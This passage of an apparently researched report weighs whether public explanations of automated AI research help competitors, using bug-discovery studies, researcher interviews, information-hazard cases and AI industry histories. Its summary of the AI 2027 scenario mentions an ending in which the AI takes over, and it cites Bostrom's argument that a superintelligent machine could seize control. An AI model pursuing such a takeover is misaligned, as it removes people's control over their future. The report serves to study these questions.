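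Duplicates would have become more common even if AI tools searched at random. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of reports, so a 20-fold rise in reports creates about 400 times as many pairs that might match. Showing that AI tools converge on the same flaws requires comparing the overlap in their findings with the overlap expected by chance.

*PROBE* (2026) makes such a comparison. The researchers ran an AI agent several times on the same code and measured what share of one run's findings another run repeated, and what share of the bugs found by people it also caught. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the median ratio of the first share to the second was 6.3 across 28 types of bug, and the lowest was 2.9. Different models also tended to find the same bugs. When all nine Luna runs had found a bug from the human list, another model found it 87% of the time, compared with 5% when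 no Luna run had found it. Random searching would have given between 12% and 17%.

Someone who uses a widely available model to find a flaw has good reason to think that others can find it too. This reasoning doesn't apply to a flaw someone found by hand, because AI agents mostly find different flaws than people do.

The other person's model also matters. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave each of three models three attempts at finding each of six bugs associated with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. GPT-5.5 found three of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none. But Kimi's 18 attempts cost $3.50 in total, against about $61 for GPT-5.5, so its user could have afforded many more. More attempts seem to help. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), models well short of the frontier rediscovered most of a set of AI-found flaws over multiple runs, though no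 single run found most of them. However, the test gave the models the files that contained the flaws, which removed much of the searching.

AI tools have also shown how much insiders had missed. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on AI and software flaws, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old in several large software projects between 6 and 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. Experts and automated tests had been checking some of this code for years. A few attackers may have known about some of these flaws, but if that knowledge had been widespread, somebody would probably have reported more of them sooner. A new tool seems to let many people find, within weeks, flaws that almost nobody knew about.

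The same might happen in AI research. If several developers ask similar models which experiments to run, they may get similar suggestions, and a published method would then save each of them less time. The lack of original components in Jaffe and Sherburn's submissions is consistent with this. But nobody knows whether a suggestion works until somebody has tested it, and developers with fewer chips can test fewer suggestions.

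### What AI developers already know

Nobody can measure rediscovery among AI developers, because they don't report their methods to a common list. But the goals and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published show that the leading developers know the general idea, which is decades old. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about machines that could design better machines, and in 2026 ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, planned a workshop on AI systems that improve themselves.

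Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

All the participants at frontier companies said they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself. One said the company's leaders raised the risks themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics had often given the subject much less thought, and one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about it at all. Another participant said anyone who brought it up in academic circles risked looking like a crackpot.

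Of all 25 participants, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to it through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could come to improve themselves repeatedly.

This wasn't a random sample. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on the subject, eight through related workshops, and ten through personal connections and recommendations. People who agree to spend an hour on a subject are likely to take it seriously, so "20 of 25" almost certainly overstates how concerned AI researchers in general are. A single author identified the themes, and an AI model sorted some of the answers into categories. The interviews also took place before most of the 2026 evidence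 on how well AI does research, and some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since.

Seven people are also too few to represent the staff of several companies. Even if a third of the staff had never discussed the subject, there would be about a 6% chance that seven people picked at random would all say they had. But the argument depends mainly on whether the people who decide how a company uses its chips know, and those people set and announce the goals.

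There is less evidence about followers. In 2025, one participant, a professor from China, said that Chinese AI companies cared mainly about applications and that people on Chinese social media thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away. This is one person's impression, but if it was accurate, some developers with capable staff had heard of the idea without taking it seriously.

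### Knowing the idea and knowing what works

A developer can know that AI can do AI research without knowing which experiments to run, how to organise the agents, or how to tell a real improvement from a lucky result. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 15 participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the first to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily produce many of both.

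If those two are right, the most valuable thing a leading developer knows is which ideas on the list worked. Competitors may have thought of every idea without knowing which ones work. When a company publishes that a certain method worked on a large model, it saves others from having to test the alternatives, even if the method surprises nobody.

Leading developers seem to draw a similar line, publishing their goals and overall figures but withholding much of the detail, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, and according to the paper's abstract, 17 of them thought companies or governments would increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for themselves. In the detailed results, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal, while a fifth expected public release and the rest thought it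 would depend. The counts don't match, but both show more people expecting secrecy than openness. The most common reason, which came up in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors.

In three interviews, participants doubted that companies could keep a lead by staying quiet, because employees change jobs, spies steal information and other teams make the same discoveries. A competitor can also copy some of a released model's abilities by training its own model on the released model's outputs, a technique called distillation, without learning how the developer produced those abilities. The participants were giving opinions about how knowledge spreads, and nobody in the study measured how long it takes. The delay matters because if a method usually reaches competitors within three weeks, publishing it changes little, but if it takes a year, "they already know" will be false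 for most of that year.

### The dispute over AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026, a dispute about cryptography raised the question of how long a few AI developers can keep a discovery to themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. The National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*.

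The companies replied on December 5 in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. But they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

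The companies and Goldwasser disagree less than it might seem. Restricting the findings makes sense only if some capable people don't have them yet. Goldwasser warns that those people may get them anyway, which limits how long the restriction can help. Both can be true if others are, say, a year behind. Defenders then have a year to replace whatever is weak, and slowing their research would waste some of that time. Neither side has published evidence of how far behind others are, and the companies have good reason not to reveal enough for outsiders to judge.

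The public now knows that AI can find weaknesses in cryptography and that two companies have found some. The companies evidently thought this was safe to confirm, although it could encourage others to look. They withheld the details, which would save an attacker the work of finding the weaknesses.

The argument that insiders already know is strongest for general statements of this kind and for the readers closest to the frontier. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a leading developer hasn't taken automated AI research seriously, and a 10% chance that a particular magazine article would persuade such a developer to start six months earlier. With these numbers, which are invented and probably too high, the article would save the developer an average of 0.006 months, or a little over four hours.

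## When the argument that insiders already know fails

An article that saves a leading developer four hours on average might save another reader much more. A company that owns many chips might have a 40% chance of not yet having taken automated AI research seriously, compared with 1% for the leading developer. In that case, the article would save the company about a week on average.

In this example, the argument that insiders already know fails because too few readers already know the idea. It can also fail when every reader has heard of the idea, because people often hear of an idea without pursuing it or working out how the pieces fit together.

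### Some people know, but most do not

The claim that attackers already know about a flaw is true even if only one attacker knows. In Bilge and Dumitras's study, a few attackers had been using secret flaws for an average of ten months, and attacks still multiplied after the flaws became public.

A similar argument came up in the debate over AI that writes humanlike text. Publishing the research can seem harmless because governments that run disinformation campaigns may well employ researchers who could build such a system unaided. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe object that an author has to consider everyone who might misuse the work, not just the most capable. They also argue that many groups could rebuild a system from a published paper, but very few outside the AI research community could have come up with the idea. A group that is able to build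 a system may therefore still have needed the paper to think of it.

The argument fails only if some of the uninformed can act on what they learn, and most can't. Suppose ten companies have enough chips for serious automated research, and four of them already use a certain method. An author who says that the leading developers know the method is right, but publication would still reach the other six, which could use it.

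### People know but do nothing about it

In November 2001, thieves took two computers from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul, the night before the city fell to the Northern Alliance. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought them for $1,100 (ArtsJournal 2004, recounting Cullison's article in *The Atlantic*). Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one of them.

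The files included a message that Zawahiri sent to al-Qaeda's military commander, Mohammed Atef, on April 15, 1999. Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that, dangerous as such weapons were, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had kept saying in public how worried it was that they were simple to make from materials anyone could get. The message appears in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, which adds that Zawahiri and Atef started a weapons programme the following month, after studying Western biomedical books, with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000.

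The programme didn't get very far. In its files, al-Qaeda claimed "significant progress" within months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda is said to focus again on WMD*. But materials US authorities found in Afghanistan after the invasion suggested the group was still a few years away from an anthrax weapon.

Zawahiri's message is rare direct evidence that public warnings can prompt someone to pursue the danger they describe. But it is a single remark to a colleague whose support he presumably wanted. Al-Qaeda's leaders had long wanted weapons of mass destruction and regarded getting them as a religious duty, so the warnings probably steered an existing search rather than starting one. And because the warnings were repeated, leaving out any one of them would probably have changed nothing.

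Al-Qaeda also learned from the warnings that the weapons were easy to make, which may have mattered as much as learning that they were dangerous. Similarly, an article that describes automated AI research as both decisive and cheap gives readers more reason to try it than one that explains how many chips it takes.

Nonlinear, a group that helps launch charitable projects, gives another example in its summary of writing on information hazards. For a long time, anyone could have poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, but people started doing it only when the idea got publicity. The idea alone was enough because poisoning capsules takes almost no skill, but it wasn't enough for an anthrax weapon, which takes a great deal of skill to make. Automated AI research is much closer to the anthrax case, except that some people who read about it already have the staff and equipment.

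### The pieces are public but scattered

Even when every fact in an explanation is public, hardly anyone may have put those facts together. A newcomer has to find the relevant papers, decide which to trust and work out how they fit together. A good summary does this work once for everyone, which makes the field easier to enter.

Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested whether such summaries influence researchers. They searched textbooks and courses at leading universities for graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't yet cover, and PhD students wrote 43 articles of about 240 words each. In January 2015, Thompson and Hanley uploaded a random half and held back the rest. They then compared the wording of all 43 articles with that of chemistry papers that Elsevier journals published in the six months before the upload and between three and nine months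 after it.

After the upload, the journals' wording moved slightly towards the uploaded articles and away from those Thompson and Hanley had held back. The average difference was only about 2% of the starting similarity, but most of it came from papers on closely related topics. The number of highly similar papers rose by about 7%, or 41 papers per Wikipedia article. Elsevier has about 16% of the market, so Thompson and Hanley estimate that each article influenced about 250 papers "to some extent". The articles covered standard course material, so they must have influenced papers mostly by making that material easier to find and understand.

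The effect was largest in the introductions of papers, where authors explain how their work relates to the field. In the methods sections it was less than half as large, and the margin of error included zero. Chemists plan their experiments long before they publish, so nine months was too short for Thompson and Hanley to detect most changes of method. The trial is good evidence that summaries change how researchers describe their field, but it can't show whether summaries change which experiments researchers do.

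Thompson and Hanley found the strongest effect among scientists in the richest countries and none in the poorest. They suggest this may be because scientists in poor countries use Wikipedia less or can't get the journal papers its articles cite. If the second explanation is right, a free summary mostly helps people who already have the other resources they need to use it, as Shevlane and Dafoe's framework would predict.

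The trial also offers weak evidence that papers gain citations from being listed as references in the uploaded articles. One estimate is that they received 91% more citations than papers listed in the articles held back, but it rests on 107 references, and a different statistical method gives a gain of just over 20% that could easily be chance. In an earlier version of the paper, Thompson and Hanley also adjusted for how often other papers had cited each reference before the trial. The apparent effect of Wikipedia page views then shrank by about 85% and was no longer distinguishable from zero, which suggests that much of the difference in citations existed before the trial.

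Biasi and Moser, whom Thompson and Hanley cite, provide better evidence that cheaper access leads to more research. They studied a Second World War programme that made German textbooks more accessible to American researchers, and found that it led to more papers, books, patents and PhDs in the fields the textbooks covered. But a textbook teaches methods in detail, so it is more useful to a researcher than an explanation written for the public.

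A written summary probably also saves readers less work now than it did in 2015, because anyone can ask an AI model to collect the papers on a subject and explain how they fit together. Readers still have to think of asking, so AI models weaken a summary's knowledge effect more than its attention effect.

### What publicity does to citations

Newspaper coverage can draw researchers' attention to a paper without adding to its content. In 1991, the sociologist David Phillips and colleagues measured this effect for articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1979. According to a press release from Phillips's university (UCSD, 1991), they compared articles that the *New York Times* had covered with similar ones from the same issues that it hadn't. The covered articles received 73% more citations in the first year, and significantly more in each of the ten years after publication.

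During a strike in 1978, the newspaper's staff went on selecting articles for an edition that nobody could buy, which let Phillips test whether the newspaper had simply picked the best articles. Phillips found that the articles selected during the strike had no such advantage, and concluded that the coverage itself caused the advantage. But the strike lasted only about three months, so it covered a dozen or so weekly issues of the journal, which is a small sample for ruling one out.

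Trials of social media promotion have mostly found much less. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) had 11 scientists, most with large followings, post about ten randomly chosen papers each. The researchers compared these 110 papers with 440 others from the same journals and months. In the journals with download data, people downloaded the promoted papers 3.9 times as often on the day of the post. After three years, the promoted papers had 7% or 12% more citations, depending on the database, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

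Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues (2025), in *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?*, followed 177 neurosurgery papers for four and a half years after the journal posted about a randomly chosen half of them. The promoted papers averaged 12.8 citations and the others 16.5. The difference could be due to chance, but the upper end of the confidence interval is a gain of only about 5%. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports no significant difference in citations among 162 papers after a year.

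More intensive promotion has sometimes worked better. Branch and colleagues describe a trial in which 24 papers from the journal *Cephalalgia* were promoted through press releases, news outlets, Wikipedia and several social networks. These papers received 11% to 19% more citations than 24 others, depending on the database, though the 11% difference could be due to chance. *Citation Advantage of Promoted Articles in a Cross-Publisher Distribution Platform* (Kudlow, Brown and Eysenbach, 2021) reports a much larger effect from a trial with 3,200 papers. Half of them appeared as promoted links on a network of publishers' websites for six months, and after a year they had 50% more citations than the other half. At least one of the three authors works for TrendMD, the company that runs the network.

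Differences in readership probably explain part of the disagreement. A post in Branch and colleagues' trial sent an average of 18 people to the paper. Each page in the Wikipedia trial had more than 4,400 views a month, many presumably from people looking for that topic. A post also competes with hundreds of others, whereas a doctor in 1979 had far fewer ways to hear about new research.

None of these trials measured whether research went faster. A doctor who cites a paper because it was in the newspaper might otherwise have cited a different one, in which case the publicity only changed which paper got credit. If citations are a fair guide, one more article about automated AI research is unlikely to change what researchers do unless many of them read it.

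### Everyone knows, but not that the others know

In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Everybody can know a fact without it being common knowledge, and the difference matters to anyone whose decision depends on what other people will do.

Suppose ten investors each privately believe that automated AI research will work. A new company in the field needs money from several of them. Each investor who joins gains $30 million if enough others do too and loses $10 million if they don't, so investing is worthwhile only if the chance that enough others join is above 25%. If each investor thinks the rest are sceptical and puts this chance at 10%, nobody invests. Then a prominent article appears, and each investor sees the others discussing it seriously. If this raises their estimates to 50%, all ten will invest, even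 though none of them has learned anything new about AI.

Rival governments might reason in a similar way. A government that privately thinks automated AI research could bring a military advantage may hold back while it believes its rivals aren't interested. Once the subject is widely reported, it has to assume its rivals are interested too.

There is little evidence for this mechanism. Nonlinear says in its summary that secrecy keeps talented people and funding out of a field by making it look empty, but offers no data. Some academics may also keep quiet about self-improving AI for fear of looking like crackpots, without realising that their colleagues take it seriously too. One participant in Field and colleagues' study described the risk of looking like a crackpot.

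Any particular explanation may come too late to have this effect, because investors and governments can already see OpenAI's target date and the frontier employees' open letter, and can assume that others have seen them too. Common knowledge can also help people slow down, since two governments are unlikely to agree to do so unless each knows that the other takes the danger seriously.

### "Soon" is not "already"

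An author may admit that readers don't know something yet but argue that they will find out soon. Coordinated disclosure of software flaws exists because even a short delay can matter. If attackers would find a flaw in 60 days and the software's maker needs 30 days to write a patch, publishing today gives attackers a month to exploit the flaw before a patch exists. Publishing after the patch is ready avoids this.

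For AI research, the time-saved formula gives an idea of what a short delay is worth. Suppose a follower would work out a method in three months anyway. There is a 90% chance that it doesn't have the method yet, and a 50% chance that it would absorb and use a published version. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Publication then saves it an average of

**0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.35 months**

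Whether this matters depends on how much time the leader needs. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and wants to pause for five months to run safety tests. If the follower learns the method from the publication and gains the full three months, it catches up two months before the tests end. There is a 45% chance of this. If the tests take only two months, the leader finishes them before the follower catches up, even with the publication.

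If the follower can make progress without the method, and having it makes its research 1.38 times as fast, publication saves the follower only about 0.8 months. It catches up with the leader after 5.2 months, and the leader finishes its tests just in time. So an author who says "they'll have it in three months" also needs to know whether anyone is stuck without the method.

Authors can also rarely be certain that someone else will publish soon. Nonlinear quotes the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis, who would accept publishing ahead of someone more reckless only in the rare cases where the author knows that person is about to publish. This rule is sensible because an author who waits can still publish later but can't take the information back once it is out.

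### Everyone can use the same excuse

When researchers are tempted to argue that another group will publish a risky result anyway, Shevlane and Dafoe recommend they instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, illustrates the problem. OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions because it worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. A University of Washington team then published code for Grover, a system designed to write fake news so that researchers could study the threat. The team argued, among other things, that malicious people could easily build their own. Two master's students at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2, partly to show that withholding it was futile because it was easy to copy. After each release, the next team could more accurately say that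 the technology was already available.

Each group can be right that its own silence makes little difference, even when the effect would be large if every group held back. Suppose five groups have the same result, and each independently has a 50% chance of publishing it within a year. The chance that it stays unpublished all year is about 3%. If one group keeps quiet, that chance rises only to about 6%. But if all five reduce their chance of publishing to 10%, it rises to 59%.

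An author writing about automated AI research might object that they control only their own text. If the other four groups will publish regardless, keeping quiet deprives the public of an explanation and delays almost nobody. The GPT-2 case supports this objection, since OpenAI's restraint didn't stop the other teams. The objection is strongest for an author whom nobody would imitate. A leading developer or a major journal has more influence over what others consider normal, so it has more reason to ask Shevlane and Dafoe's question.

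Staying silent won't always be the answer to that question. If everyone who understands automated AI research stopped explaining it, the developers would carry on and legislators would know even less about it. Someone could reasonably want the whole field to explain what is happening while keeping working methods private. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only how publishing affects misuse. They list greater civilian control over science among the benefits an author has to weigh separately.

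### Insiders misjudge what outsiders know

People who have worked on a subject for years can easily forget how little of it other people know. Nonlinear's summary warns against this "typical mind fallacy", since most people may not know information that is familiar to you or that anyone could look up. Price made the same point about the encyclopaedia article on lock-picking.

Insiders may also misjudge where other experts get their information. Thompson and Hanley cite pre-internet surveys in which 60% of medical school faculty in Wisconsin and 89% of physicians in North Carolina said they had learned of new scientific developments through the mass media. They also note that only about one scientific article in 10,000 cites Wikipedia, although their trial suggests that Wikipedia influences many more. If AI researchers are similar, some will pick up ideas from magazine articles without mentioning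 it, and a developer that asks its staff where their ideas came from may not find out.

Field and colleagues found a gap between frontier staff and academics in how seriously they take self-improving AI, so an author who talks mainly to frontier staff could easily conclude, wrongly, that every capable researcher takes it seriously.

Outsiders can make the opposite mistake and treat a widely known idea as a dangerous secret. Nonlinear's summary includes the argument that experts have probably already thought of any idea that a non-expert can come up with in a day. Florian Dorner, who added comments to the summary, points out that the experts might have agreed not to publicise it. An outsider can't easily tell whether experts find an idea trivial or are keeping quiet about it, so it makes sense to ask one of them privately before publishing.

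### Four questions for the author

An author can check the argument by asking exactly who knows what, how long they have known it, and whether they are acting on it. The answers need to be about the readers who could use the text.

| Question | Answer that supports the argument | Answer that undermines it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who exactly knows? | Every developer with enough chips to use the information | The two leading companies |
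| What exactly do they know? | Everything useful in the text | The general idea, while the text gives a working method |
| Since when? | Long enough to have tried it | They don't yet, but they probably will by next year |
| Are they acting on it? | They have assigned staff and chips to it | They have heard of it and think it is decades away |

The argument that insiders already know passes every question when applied to OpenAI and a magazine article on why automated AI research matters, because the company has published its goal and figures on its progress. The argument may fail at the second question for a paper that presents a new way of organising AI agents, since other developers may know only the general idea.

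The last question is usually the hardest to answer from outside. An author can look at which researchers a company hires, what it publishes and how many chips it buys. But a company that says nothing about automated AI research may have no interest in it or may be doing it in secret.

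## What followed public accounts of automated AI research

AI companies rarely say why they took up an idea, but several founders have named their influences, and a lawsuit has made some of their early emails public. The influence of a published method is easier to trace, because people who copy a method usually post their copy with a date.

### Warnings and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

Eliezer Yudkowsky has written since the early 2000s about the danger of AI that improves itself. On February 3, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai"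 (tweet reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023).

Altman's remark is the best-known testimony that a warning hastened what it warned about. But he was talking about one of OpenAI's fiercest critics, and telling critics that nobody has done more to bring about what they fear is partly a joke at their expense and shifts some of the responsibility onto them. He was also recalling a decision from more than seven years earlier.

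The claim about DeepMind has better support. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares confirm that their institute, MIRI, introduced DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to their first major funder at a conference. They now regard this with "ambivalence or regret", so they had no reason to invent it. But Hassabis and Legg already had a plan and came to the conference to find money for it. MIRI's years of writing and organising had brought a sympathetic investor there, which may have saved the founders a long search.

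In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg also traced his expectations about AGI to reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001. Kurzweil was an enthusiast, so Legg could still have read his book even if every author who worried about AGI had kept quiet.

OpenAI's early emails suggest a different motive from the one in Altman's tweet. On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (full text in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk's 2016 complaint that DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, was causing "extreme mental stress". Both men seem to have worried more about Google than about anything Yudkowsky had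 written.

The two explanations overlap, though, because people worry about Google getting AGI first only if they already think AGI is possible and enormously important. Few people thought so in 2014. Altman recalled in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025) that "people were afraid to talk to me" about starting an AGI effort. According to a comment on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argues that a machine much smarter than people could take control of the future. Altman recommended it on his blog in February 2015, three months before the email to Musk.

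The warnings also affected what the founders planned to build. In November 2015, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI published. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), covering the trial of Musk's lawsuit for the Associated Press, also describe protecting humanity from AI as the cause that first brought Musk and Altman together. Both men had an interest in telling the story that way in court, but the emails predate their falling-out.

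Neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012 and large companies were hiring the people who built them, so somebody would probably have started a well-funded rival to DeepMind within a few years. There is moderate evidence that warnings influenced OpenAI's founders, but only weak evidence of how much sooner the warnings made them act, since nobody involved has offered even a guess.

The case still suggests that public explanations can affect future leaders as well as followers. OpenAI didn't exist in early 2015, so under the time-saved formula its founders were newcomers with a tiny chance of using what they had read. Five years later, their company was arguably the leader in language models. Although most newcomers fail, one that succeeds may matter more than all the others combined.

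### Forecasts for governments and investors

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series. It argues that AI systems could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, that progress would then speed up enormously, and that the US government would end up running the project to build advanced AI. Around the same time, Aschenbrenner started an investment firm backed by the founders of the payments company Stripe and other technology investors. By August 2025, the firm managed more than $1.5 billion, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

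The essay almost certainly helped the firm raise this money, since it set out the predictions the firm was betting on. But the fund mostly trades shares in established companies, such as chip and electricity suppliers. Buying shares from other investors gives a company no new money, though a higher share price can make it easier for the company to raise more. Technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so any effect the fund had on the pace of research must have been small.

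Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Aschenbrenner had made the same comparison, but so had many other people, and the commission's job is to assess competition with China. The timing is therefore only weak evidence that commissioners got the idea from the essay.

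*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, appeared in April 2025. In its month-by-month scenario, a fictional American company hands its AI research over to AI agents and pulls further ahead until, in one of two endings, the AI takes over. Field and colleagues mention in passing that the scenario gained traction among AI researchers. US Vice President J. D. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. But when Douthat asked whether the government could slow AI down if it became too dangerous, Vance worried that China wouldn't stop.

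Few readers have more influence than Vance, but nothing in his answer suggests that *AI 2027* changed what he wanted to do. The worry about China was already common in Washington, and a widely read text can mostly give people new examples to support what they already thought.

### The companies that sell automated AI research

If explanations draw people and money into the field, the effect should appear in companies founded to automate AI research. Three such companies announced more than $3 billion in funding between May and early December 2026.

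Richard Socher, former chief scientist at Salesforce, launched Recursive Superintelligence in May with $650 million at a $4.65 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026). In June, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) reported Mirendil's $200 million round. The company raised another $1 billion in November. Jeff Dean and three other former leaders of Google's AI work founded Discovery Loop in August. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports that it has raised $1.2 billion and employs 43 people.

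These founders had little need of a magazine article to learn that AI might do AI research, because they had already worked on it. Harsh Mehta of Mirendil had started and led an effort at Anthropic to automate AI research and development, and his co-founder Behnam Neyshabur had co-led a team there that aimed to build an AI scientist. The venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins traced the idea for the company to the founders' work at larger labs, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026).

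Tim Rocktäschel, a co-founder of Recursive, does refer to something he had read. He explains the company's purpose using the novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", a point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with it, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Nothing in the article suggests that he would have done something else without Lem's book.

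Many of the investors were insiders too. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in Discovery Loop. Its venture fund GV co-led Recursive's round, and Google took part in Mirendil's. Nvidia, which sells chips to all the leading developers, invested in both Recursive and Mirendil. These companies could learn about automated research from their own staff and customers.

Public writing may still have helped. The funding round that Dean describes included more than 200 individual investors, and thousands of people applied for jobs within 24 hours of the company's launch. Some of these investors and applicants presumably knew about the subject only from what they had read. Founders and investors also have a commercial reason to credit experience at a famous lab rather than public essays, because competitors can't copy that experience. So the record is consistent with a small role for public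 explanations but doesn't rule out a larger one.

Mirendil shows how know-how spreads without publication. Dina notes that its two founders from Anthropic had spent barely a year there, and that Mirendil plans to sell self-improving AI research to everyone. If Anthropic had learned anything in that year about organising such work, the founders took some of it with them.

### A post on spending a hundred times more

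In July 2020, users of the internet forum LessWrong debated a question almost identical to this report's, and the outcome is now known. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessor. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, the machine learning researcher Andy Jones argued that people had been able to build much more powerful systems for some time without realizing it. Jones put the computing cost of GPT-3 at $5 million, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $40 billion a year on research and equipment. These companies could therefore easily afford a model a hundred times larger, and Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger such projects within months.

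In the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern wrote that Google and DeepMind had the money and staff to make their models bigger, but hadn't done so because they didn't believe that this alone would work. Gwern said they lacked "the courage of their convictions".

Another reader wondered whether this comment should get much attention, since it was "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete" with OpenAI. Someone replied that any technology executive would ask why a competitor had something they didn't, and that OpenAI had itself prompted the question by releasing GPT-3 to software developers. A third commenter thought this reasoning was hasty, because any carmaker could have decided over the previous 15 years that electric cars were the future, and most had done little.

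A LessWrong moderator who promoted the post had worried about the same thing but decided that promoting it added little risk. The moderator thought that many people in machine learning already held Jones's view, that Jones said more about safety than the next author was likely to, and that the post had already spread to other sites. The first and third reasons are versions of the "they already know" argument.

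Later events mostly support the moderator. Nine months later, Jones wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". Nobody had announced a model trained with close to a hundred times GPT-3's computing power. Persuading people with large budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought", and Jones knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety.

Google and DeepMind did change course. About two years after the post, Gwern wrote that both had "moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020". In November and December 2020, four months after the post, DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. But training it took only about twice as much computing as GPT-3. Gwern also dated the change from GPT-3 rather than from the post, and attributed it to results that "just kept happening".

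The evidence that Jones's post or Gwern's comment sped anyone up is weak. The evidence that they had no large, quick effect is better, because Jones had made a prediction that could be tested. GPT-3 was a better argument than either and much better known. An executive unconvinced by GPT-3 itself was unlikely to change course because of a forum comment about it.

### Reasoning models with and without a recipe

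On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts, and that answers improved with more training and with more time spent reasoning. It didn't describe the training procedure, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

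The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model 69 days after OpenAI announced o1. The full version, R1, followed on January 20, 2025, 130 days after the announcement, and scored about as well as o1 on a well-known mathematics competition. Withholding the method therefore held back a strong competitor for about four months after the announcement. OpenAI's lead was longer than that, since it must have worked on o1 for some time before announcing it.

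DeepSeek credited o1 with showing that longer reasoning improves results, which is moderate evidence that OpenAI's announcement of the model affected what DeepSeek worked on. But DeepSeek had published the core of its training method in February 2024, seven months before o1. The method has the model attempt the same problem several times and checks the answers. If one attempt in four is right, training makes that attempt more likely and the other three less likely. DeepSeek would probably have applied this method to longer reasoning eventually without the announcement.

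DeepSeek published both its recipe for R1 and the trained model. Four days later, a group led by Jiayi Pan at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that a small model trained in much the same way had learned on its own to check its work. The experiment cost less than $30. The model had three billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion, and it only played a number game.

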